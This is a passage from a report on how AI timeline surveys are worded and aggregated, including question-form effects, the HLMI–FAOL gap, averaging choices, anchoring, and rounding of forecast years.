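The largest of these surveys took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the team wrote to about 20,000 authors, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to take part. About 15% responded. The team had also tested the questions on people who thought aloud while answering, so careless drafting is unlikely to have caused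 the effects described below. The sample is slightly skewed, because people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level machines sooner. A fully representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Surveys can ask when an event will happen in two ways. In the *fixed-years* form, the organisers name a year and the respondent gives the probability that the event will have happened by then. In the *fixed-probabilities* form, the organisers name a probability and the respondent gives the year by which the event is that likely to have happened. AI Impacts randomly assigned half its respondents to each form for the whole questionnaire. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the fixed-years group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and the fixed-probabilities group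 gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

A person with a settled belief would give consistent answers to either form. Someone whose median is January 2032 should answer "50%" when asked for the chance by that date. But the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and twice as far, 34 years away (2057), in the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it depends on the even split between the forms. If every respondent had received the same form, the published date would have been about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the form.

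The difference is already visible in the unprocessed answers, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated:

| Question about HLMI | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 10% | 5 years |
| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 years |
| Years until the chance is 90% | 50 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
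| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

When asked to name a year, the typical person put a 10% chance 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. When asked for the probability by a given year, the typical person reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years.

The wording had the same effect on forecasts of narrower events. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the whole job of a retail salesperson by 2043. In the other group, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

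This effect is larger than most of the changes in forecasts that make news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but the two forms of the question in the 2023 survey gave dates 17 years apart. The change between surveys was still real, because AI Impacts used both forms each time. Grace and colleagues point out that even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. But anyone who compares a survey that used only one form with a later survey that used only the other could mistake the effect of the wording for a change of opinion.

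Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes only "modest evidence" for the effect, from AI experts and from online workers who answered similar questions in 2016, and notes that the project had not seen it outside its own work. Later surveys have strengthened the evidence for questions about AI capabilities. The results were more mixed in a survey covered by *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which used both forms to ask AI researchers when AI systems would have experiences of their own. The fixed-probabilities group put the 10% point in 2030 and the 50% point in 2050. The fixed-years group gave a 25% chance by 2034 and 70% by 2100. A straight line between each group's two answers puts the fixed-years group's 50% point in about 2071, two decades later than the other group's. The fixed-years form also gave later dates in the AI Impacts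 surveys. But the same straight-line method gives the fixed-probabilities group an 18% chance by 2034, less than the fixed-years group's 25%. So the fixed-years form does not make every date later, and a reader can't correct for it by halving the wait.

One possible cause is how surveys handle "never". People who think an event has a 60% chance of never happening can express that in the fixed-years form by giving low probabilities for every year. In the fixed-probabilities form, they can't accurately say when the chance reaches 50% unless the organisers let them answer "never". The survey on subjective experience did not allow that answer, and the paper warns that this may have made the fixed-probabilities dates too early. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents typed in a number of years, and a few typed enormous numbers, which some may have meant as "never". The mean answer for a 50% chance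 of HLMI was 1,310 years, although the median was 20.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also described the event in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines can do every *task*, and full automation of labor (FAOL) means machines can do every *occupation*. In both cases, the team told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Yet in the 2023 survey, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

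The order of these dates is stranger than the gap between them, because FAOL should not come later than HLMI. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The team assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of researchers can't explain the gap.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap |
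|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, as described in a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap between tasks and occupations has persisted. It is the smallest in the series in years, but the ratio has hardly changed. The wait for FAOL was 3.9 times the wait for HLMI in 2023 (93 years against 24) and 4.1 times in 2024 (74 against 18). Portfolio gives only combined dates, so it is unclear whether the difference between fixed years and fixed probabilities persisted as well. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and researchers at the leading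 AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names.

Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap, and consider three explanations.

If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, because the words "task" and "occupation" bring different things to mind. Sarma and colleagues present it this way in their review, but they attach the older, less demanding definition of HLMI to the 2047 date. With that definition, the questions would describe quite different events, and much of the gap would need no psychological explanation.

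Respondents may instead see the events as less closely connected than the definitions imply. "Every task" might suggest a list of separate, well-defined activities, whereas a surgeon or a head teacher also has to notice what needs doing, deal with other people and answer for the result. If so, people who answered the HLMI question were thinking of something easier than the question literally describes. The 2047 date would then be too early for HLMI as defined, and the FAOL date would be closer to what the researchers believe about HLMI.

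The third explanation is that respondents read different material before answering each question. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about one of the last jobs to be automated has a reason to give a late date for all jobs, since full automation includes that job.

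A rough calculation suggests that the instruction to assume no disruption explains only part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the average chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the average chance of HLMI, assuming no disruption, is above 50%. If the two events were the same and only the instruction separated the answers, the chance of no major disruption multiplied by the chance of HLMI without disruption could be at most 20%. Respondents would then have to put the chance of no major disruption at 40% or less, so they would have to think that war, economic collapse or something similar will more likely than not interrupt science by 2051. Some may think so, but it seems unlikely to be the typical view, so the list of occupations or the wording of the event itself probably accounts for most of the gap.

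Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the way to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress is steady, someone who has seen 30% of the distance covered in 8 years should expect the remaining 70% to take 8 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 19 years. The survey's median result was also about 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because the question concerns a single area, such as translation or computer vision, and an event that requires machines to do everything cannot happen until the slowest area reaches human level.

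Works that report a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so their readers may not learn that there is another for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the results and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A forecaster can quote the survey accurately and still move a target year by more than half a century, depending on which date they choose.

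### From the answers to a published year

AI Impacts calculated the survey's aggregate date of 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaging the curves. Both steps require choices that the answers do not determine.

The curves matter because the answers often stop short of the 50% point. The fixed-years questions on FAOL went only 50 years ahead, to 2073, and the median respondent gave it a 10% chance by then. The published date of 2116 is later than any year those respondents considered, so for many of them the date has to come from the curve. For someone who gives the median answers of 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50, a lognormal curve through those two points reaches 50% after 229 years, in 2252. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, passes through the same two points but reaches 50% after 142 years, in 2165.

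AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. Gamma curves have only two adjustable parameters, so they generally can't match all three answers exactly, and some fits are poor. For one respondent who put the chance of an event at 90% after 150 years, the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers exactly. He expected this to matter, but it made very little difference to the combined result. He finds this somewhat surprising and has not fully explained it, though most of the original fits were acceptable. Readers can therefore worry less about the choice of curve in a combined forecast from hundreds of people than in one person's forecast.

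The choice of average has a larger effect. AI Impacts takes the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski prefers the median. The two differ greatly when opinion is lopsided. For the chance of FAOL within 50 years, the median answer was 10% but the mean was 25%, because a minority gave high probabilities. For late years, most people are nearly certain that the event will have happened, and a minority of doubters pulls the mean below the median. The mean therefore gives earlier dates for low probabilities and later dates for high ones than the median does.

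Averaging the *years* instead of the probabilities doesn't solve the problem, since a few huge answers dominate the mean. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) shows the same problem on a smaller scale in answers from 2012 and 2013, where the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI (in the older sense) was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Forecasters sometimes recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. It fails on these data because many respondents gave a chance of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the result.

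Adamczewski made one more change. He treated HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of the same event and pooled the answers with equal weight:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

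His figure of 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the 2116 in the published paper. The median date of 2073 comes mainly from the pooling, since he found that his other changes barely moved the 50% dates for tasks and occupations. The 80% date of 2103 shows the effect of changing the averaging method, because it is earlier than either of the separate dates, which could not happen if he had pooled the answers and kept the mean.

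The 2073 date is a sensible summary of 2047 and 2116 if the gap between them is a framing effect, since neither wording then deserves priority. If respondents understood the questions as two different events, 2073 does not estimate the date of either one. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the pooling and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is much more confident that readers should see how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. The original charts showed a narrow 95% confidence interval around the average, which measures how precisely the average was estimated, not how closely the researchers agree. He recommends giving the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single median year.

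### What panelists expect other panelists to say

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public every month. Many of LEAP's questions are about things that can be measured later. For example, Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%.

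No such measurement exists for the question "How fast is AI progressing?" The institute instead wrote three scenarios for 2030, the fastest of which it called "rapid", and asked panelists to predict which one other panelists would choose in 2030 as closest to reality. A later vote of the panel can settle the question. The institute first reported the result as an ordinary probability, saying that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

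Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the panelists had not answered that question. The blogger titotal, who played an important part in the criticism, later published a full account of the error. The institute agreed and changed both its report and the forum post. The corrected sentence states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

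Two imaginary panelists show why the correction matters. Anna thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Ben is certain that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The expected share is 23% for both, but Anna puts the chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario at 23%, and Ben puts it at zero. The share and the probability are the same only if the panelists will all agree in 2030, which is doubtful given how much experts disagree now.

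The ready-made scenarios cause a separate problem that the new wording can't remove. A panelist in 2030 has to pick the closest of three descriptions, and even the closest may fit poorly. If AI has done some of what the rapid scenario describes but failed at the rest, a large majority could choose that scenario even though it hasn't come true. The institute allows for this in its revised wording, which refers to a scenario that "matches some of these claims". The result also depends on where the writers placed the three scenarios. If they had made the middle one more ambitious, some votes would have moved to it from the rapid one, even though nobody's expectations of AI had changed.

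LEAP's 2026 median for AGI is 2050, eight years later than AI Impacts' latest date for HLMI, 2042. Yet HLMI is on its face harder than AGI as LEAP's panel defines it, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical work, more cheaply than people. The two groups contain different people who answered at different times, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, but it does show that a stricter definition on paper need not lead to a later date. The meaning of such a median also depends on whether it assumes that the event will happen. If a panel gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving this century, and 2050 is the median among the cases in which it does, the chance by 2050 is half of 75%, or 37.5%.

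### How to ask

People who commission surveys can't remove these effects, but they can measure them and publish their size. AI Impacts already does part of this. Grace writes that her team keeps all the question variants in each new survey because early results were sensitive to them. A fuller procedure has four steps.

1. Give each form to a random half of the respondents, and let people answer "never" in both. The organisers can then compare the halves without fitting any curve. For a chosen year, they count how many people in the fixed-years group gave a chance of 50% or more, and how many in the other group put the 50% point in that year or earlier. For the retail salesperson and 2043, these shares were about 50% and 85%. With only 50 people in each group, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 35 is clear even in a small survey.

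2. Vary the checkpoint years. Suppose that in January 2027 one group gives probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead and another for 5, 15 and 30. If respondents are consulting a settled belief, their answers will fall on one curve. If both groups answer 10%, 30% and 50%, they are responding to the position of each year in the list, and the 50% date moves from 2067 to 2057 because the organisers chose different years.

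3. Separate the description of the event from the questions that come before it. Some respondents should date HLMI after the list of occupations, and some should date FAOL without it. The instruction about disruption should appear before both events for half the sample and before neither for the rest. If the gap of decades follows the list, the list caused it. If it stays with the words "task" and "occupation", respondents are either reacting to the words or thinking of different events, and a follow-up question about what they had in mind can help to tell which.

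4. Publish the exact questions, the raw answers and a separate date for each form. Adamczewski could reanalyse the 2023 survey only because the individual answers were available. They also reveal habits that a smooth curve hides, such as a preference for round numbers. For HLMI in 2023, a fair summary would have been "2040 or 2057 depending on the form of the question, 2047 combined", with the FAOL date beside it.

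A forecaster can run the first check alone by answering both forms of the question a few days apart. Suppose she names January 2032 as her median and, the following week, gives a 55% chance that the event will have happened by the end of 2036. Under the lognormal belief used earlier, a median of January 2032 implies a 78% chance by then. If she keeps the same spread and trusts the 55% instead, her median becomes December 2035. She then has to work out which answer better reflects her reasons, or publish both dates. A forecaster who answers consistently in both forms can still be wrong, so how well survey and panel forecasts have matched later events has to be checked separately.

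## Anchoring and the pull of round numbers

A number that a forecaster saw beforehand can influence her answers to both forms of a question, making them consistent with each other. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*. People also favor round figures, so their answers cluster on years such as 2030, which statisticians call *heaping*. Either effect can fill a list of forecasts with the same year, but the two distort forecasts by different amounts and need different tests.

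### What the anchoring experiments measured

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked participants to estimate the percentage. Those who started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who started from 65 gave 45%, even though they had all watched the wheel produce the number. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

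Psychologists measure anchoring with an *anchoring index*, which is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no influence, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), a methods paper, calls anchoring one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions.

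An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The group that saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median answer of 512, and the group that saw them in descending order gave 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards far too little. Someone who judges exponential progress by feel may make the same mistake. An 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours grows to 50 hours after four doublings and nearly 1,600 after nine. A person who works out the first four doublings and guesses the rest will probably guess too low, which would make her forecast too late.

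Anchoring can also make a forecast too early if the event needs many steps and the forecaster starts from the chance of one of them. In a study by Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble after each draw. Most preferred the second bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning and the first had 50%. Tversky and Kahneman link this error to excessive optimism about whether projects will finish on time. If AGI needs seven independent advances, each with a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, the chance of having all seven by then is also 48%. But if any one of seven independent routes would be enough, and each has a 10% chance of working by then, the chance that at least one works is 52%. A forecaster who starts from 10% will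 tend to underestimate it.

### Dates as anchors

Suppose organisers ask one group whether AGI will come before or after 2028 and another whether it will come before or after 2060, and then ask both for a median year. If the dates influenced these forecasts as strongly as the wheel influenced its audience's estimates, with an anchoring index of 0.36, the two medians would be about 11.5 years apart.

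The closest experiment to this found no such effect. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups each read a different date for the arrival of job-threatening AI (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth read no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's. If the wheel's index had applied here, the 2026 and 2060 groups' estimates would have differed by about 12 years, but the dates did not meaningfully change the estimates.

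The experiment was not designed to test anchoring, and its differences from the wheel experiment could explain the result. Participants read the date in a passage about expert predictions, and nobody asked them to compare it with their own estimate. The date was also for the arrival of AI, while the question was about jobs, and people know a good deal about their own jobs. Some participants may have dismissed the early dates. Only the group that read 2060 became significantly more worried about losing work, and the researchers suggest this may be because that date seemed more credible.

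The claim that dates anchor *expert* forecasts of AI therefore rests on analogy, though two findings support it. Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced researchers make the same kinds of error as everyone else when they judge intuitively. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, point out that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and people who date human-level AI get almost no feedback. But experts can also calculate a date from a formula, which leaves less room for an anchor. The anchor can still affect the inputs. The earlier calculation, for example, reached the seemingly unrounded date of May 2029 from a doubling time of four months and a target of one working year, both round numbers that other forecasters use.

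### Rounding and attraction

Rounding happens after a belief has formed. A forecaster whose median is 2031 may say "about 2030" because the exact year would suggest more precision than she has. The error of a year or two is minor when her 10th and 90th percentiles are 14 years apart, as they are for the lognormal belief used throughout this report. But rounding can mislead a reader who wants a probability. That belief has a median of January 2032 and puts the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at 40%, so a reader who takes "2030" to mean even odds by then overestimates the chance by 10 percentage points.

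Attraction to a date happens while the forecaster is forming her belief. Suppose her own evidence points to 2040, but almost everyone she reads discusses 2030. If that date shifts her estimate as strongly as the wheel did in the anchoring experiment, her forecast becomes 2040 − 0.36 × 10, or about 2036. This error is larger than most rounding errors and harder to notice, because 2036 isn't a round year and a count of round years would miss it.

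Rounding and attraction to a prominent date also affect a group's average differently. When people round to the nearest multiple of five, 2028 and 2029 move later and 2031 and 2032 move earlier, so the errors largely cancel. Attraction moves every date towards the anchor, which shifts the average and makes forecasters appear to agree more than their evidence warrants. Organisers can detect attraction by comparing forecasters who have seen a prominent date with similar ones who have not. A cluster of forecasts at 2030 isn't enough to show attraction, because it may include people who rounded 2031, people who had no view and borrowed 2030, and people whose evidence led them there.

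### Round years and round distances

Forecasters can round the calendar year ("2030") or the distance to it ("in 20 years"). AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers asked half its respondents for a number of years, and Adamczewski published the answers at three points in their range:

| Event | Chance | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
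| HLMI | 50% | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| HLMI | 90% | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| FAOL | 10% | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
| FAOL | 50% | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |
| FAOL | 90% | 35 years | 100 years | 500 years |

Sixteen of these 18 numbers are multiples of five. But the median answers for HLMI, counted from 2023, fall in 2028, 2043 and 2073, which don't look round, so someone who checked only calendar years would conclude that the respondents hadn't rounded. The two numbers that aren't multiples of five, 2 and 7 years, correspond to 2025 and 2030, so some respondents who didn't round the number of years may have been thinking of a round calendar year.

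A check for rounding has to cover both the target year and the number of years until then. It works best for forecasts made in years such as 2023 or 2027. In 2025, "in five years" and "2030" were the same answer, so nobody could tell from the answer alone whether the forecaster had rounded the number of years or the target year.

Probabilities also cluster at round numbers. In the other half of the survey, respondents gave the chance of each event by fixed dates, and 16 of the 18 corresponding figures are again multiples of 5%. The answer "50%" is particularly ambiguous because it can mean that the two outcomes are equally likely or that the respondent has no idea. Tversky and Kahneman also describe even odds as a natural starting point for judging any probability, so people who adjust too little will stay close to 50%.

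The median answer for the chance of HLMI within 40 years was exactly 50%, and such a result can depend on whether people who answer 50% mean it as a probability or mean "no idea". For example, if 42 of 100 respondents answer less than 50%, 25 answer 50% and 33 answer more, the median is 50%, and the organisers report the year 40 years away as the median date. If 20 of the 25 meant "no idea" and the organisers leave them out, 42 of the remaining 80 are below 50%, so the median falls below 50% and the date moves later. A follow-up question to everyone who answers 50% would show how many meant it as a probability.

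*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found a pattern that could come from the same habit. It asked AI researchers and members of the public to guess the median answer each group would give. Both groups guessed too high for the chance of AI with experiences of its own by 2034. They may have started from 50%, or they may have thought other people expected such AI sooner. For the year when the chance would reach 50%, each group's typical guess about its own members matched their actual median, 2050. That could reflect a shared belief about AI or a shared sense that 2050 is the usual answer.

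### Measuring a heap

A simple index shows whether a set of dates contains too many round ones. If forecasters had no preference, about one fifth of their dates would end in 0 or 5. The index is

heaping index = (share of dates ending in 0 or 5) / (1/5) × 100

Whipple's index, which demographers use to find out whether people round their ages in a census, can also measure rounding in forecast years. It divides the share of dates ending in 0 or 5 by the 0.2 expected by chance, then multiplies by 100. A value of 100 means no excess of round dates, and 500 means that every date is round. If 46 of 100 forecasts end in 0 or 5, the index is 0.46 / 0.2 × 100 = 230. Chance alone would give 20 such dates with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so 46 is 6.5 standard deviations above the expected number. This calculation treats the forecasts as independent. If some forecasters copied others,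 the excess is weaker evidence of a widespread habit.

The same formula works for the number of years ahead. In the table of survey answers, the index is 444 for the years ahead and 56 for the resulting calendar dates. These two values are only an illustration, because the table's 18 figures summarise many people's answers. A real test would use the individual responses.

A high index does not prove that anyone rounded. If good evidence points to 2030, honest forecasts will cluster there, and 2030 happens to end in 0. Both of the following invented sets of 100 forecasts have an index of 230:

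| Forecast year | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3 | 9 |
| 2029 | 24 | 10 |
| 2030 | 46 | 30 |
| 2031 | 24 | 9 |
| 2032 | 3 | 7 |
| 2035 and 2040 | 0 | 16 |
| All other years | 0 | 19 |

In set A, the numbers rise smoothly to 2030 and fall smoothly after it. In set B, 2030 towers over its neighbours. To turn that impression into a number, an analyst can draw a smooth curve through the neighbouring years and read off how many forecasts to expect in 2030. For a bell-shaped peak, a quick version is

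expected count in 2030 = (n₂₀₂₉ × n₂₀₃₁)^(2/3) / (n₂₀₂₈ × n₂₀₃₂)^(1/6)

where *n* is the number of forecasts for each year. For set A this gives 48, close to the actual 46, so there is no sign of rounding. For set B it gives 10, and the actual number is 30. The expected number is somewhat too low if people rounded 2029 and 2031 to 2030, because those answers are then missing from the neighbouring years. Spreading set B's 65 forecasts for 2028 to 2032 evenly over the five years gives 13 per year and still leaves an excess of 17.

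Other round years help explain the excess of forecasts at 2030. If people are rounding in general, forecasts should also cluster at 2035 and 2040, roughly in proportion to the number of forecasts nearby. If only 2030 stands out, people have probably borrowed a popular date. Under either pattern, some forecasts may still have been pulled partway toward 2030, for example from 2040 to 2036.

### Is AGI always 15 to 25 years away?

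An old joke about AI is that it is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested a version of this claim with 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950, collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong and Sotala divided into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% year if the predictor stated one. Of the experts' dates, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as were 13 (39%) of the non-experts'. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar distribution.

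The data give only modest support to the cynical explanation for predictions about 20 years out, which is that they make the predictor's work seem important but are too distant for anyone to check during the predictor's career.

Armstrong chose the 15-to-25-year window after looking at the results. In an earlier post, *AI timeline predictions*, he set out to examine the stereotype that forecasters put AI 20 to 30 years away, found that it did not quite fit, and noted that 15 to 25 years would. Because he fitted the window to those predictions, it needs to be tested on others.

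The division into experts and non-experts was also a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column behind it recorded how people had justified their predictions, not who they were. Several people, among them the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, so their often-repeated finding that experts predict no differently from laypeople has no support in these data. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by field, with a wider window:

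| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

A smooth spread of opinion would also put many predictions in this window. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, the median prediction is 30 years ahead. A lognormal curve with that median and a sigma of 0.9 puts 33% of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, just under the 36% in the recount. It puts only 20% in the original window of 16 to 25 years, or about 19 of the 95 predictions, but Armstrong and Sotala counted 34. The original data therefore contain a surplus around 20 years, while the recount shows no clear surplus overall. Any preference for the window seems to exist mainly among AGI researchers and futurists.

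A preference for the year 2030 could also have produced the surplus. The median date in the original data was 2030, and AI Impacts notes that most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another. For anyone writing between 2005 and 2014, 2030 was 16 to 25 years away, so a preference for that year would have looked the same as a preference for "about 20 years". If forecasters were drawn to the year itself, they may have arrived at it separately. In an online discussion of the paper *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, Armstrong said his impression was that predictors rarely cited one another and that many of the dates were individual guesses.

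AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave a similar range of waits, which fits the idea that the predicted date recedes as time passes. But all six predictions made before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. A forecaster can also have good reasons to keep the wait roughly constant over time, so doing so is not a fault in itself.

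### Just within the forecaster's lifetime

A related suspicion is that people expect AGI just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted date of AGI with the predictor's expected date of death. Only 12 of the predictions (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. This is close to the 20% that would fall within that ten-year window if the differences were spread evenly over 50 years.

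Forecasters' ages provide a second test. If the law held, younger forecasters would predict longer waits than older ones, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts calculated a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. Critics who dismiss a date because it falls within the forecaster's lifetime therefore need evidence about that particular forecaster.

### Distances since 2023

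Surveys of researchers did not follow the 15-to-25-year pattern in the years when people joked about it. AI Impacts found that surveys tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are more likely to state them publicly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers with a median of 2060. It also reviews earlier surveys, most of which had medians between 2035 and 2050 if conducted before 2016, and between 2040 and 2070 if conducted from 2016 onwards. The latest median in the table below comes from the LEAP survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

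| Survey | Year of survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | 2012–2013 | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| AI Impacts (HLMI) | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts (HLMI) | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts (HLMI) | 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| LEAP (AGI) | 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

The surveys in the table did not give estimates within the window until 2023. By then, many of the most prominent forecasters were moving to shorter estimates that fell outside it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, reports that the heads of AI companies expect AGI in two to five years. It adds that within four years the average estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from 50 years to five, though it expresses reservations about the site's definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues put some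 laboratory leaders' estimates at one to four years.

A fixed habit of saying "20 years" can't explain changes of this size. The cynical explanation also fits the new dates badly, because people who predict AGI within three years will probably still be in the public eye when the date arrives. But they may have other reasons to favour a near date, and "within five years" could become another convention, so the nearer dates don't show that better evidence has replaced the old habit.

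### Weakening the pull

Forecasters can write down an estimate before they look at anyone else's. This takes almost no effort, though its effect on AI dates is unknown. A panel can measure how much its members' estimates change by collecting them before and after the members see one another's answers. Writing down an estimate first is less useful to people who follow the field closely, because they have already seen hundreds of dates. They can instead write down the inputs to a calculation, such as the doubling time and the required horizon, and accept whatever year results.

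Starting from several anchors works better for a group than for one person, who will remember her first answer. Suppose the members would say 2035 if they had seen no date. With an anchoring index of 0.36, the half that starts from 2028 will say about mid-2032, and the half that starts from 2060 will say 2044. The average of the two answers is 2038, which is too late because the midpoint of the anchors, 2044, is later than 2035. The organisers can use both anchors and both answers to calculate the index and work back to 2035. This correction assumes that early and late anchors influence people equally strongly. Menon and Zhang's results give some reason to doubt that, since people may find one date more credible than the other.

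Asking forecasters for a range before a midpoint is the best-supported method. People who start with a best guess and adjust outwards tend to stop too soon. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the true value fell outside people's 98% ranges about 30% of the time instead of 2%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have had to be more than twice as wide to miss only 2% of the time.

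Tversky and Kahneman then tried a method that does not start from the person's own best guess. One group named values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high or too low. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds for each. Without bias they would have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. Events the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, while events the second group gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time. The error shrank from 14 percentage points to 8 and changed from overconfidence to underconfidence.

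A forecaster can give the chance of AGI by 2028, 2035 and 2050 before she names a median. The fixed dates may act as anchors, and this form of question tends to produce later forecasts. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who named years predicted waits 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities for fixed dates. Starting with fixed dates should widen her range but may not improve her median.

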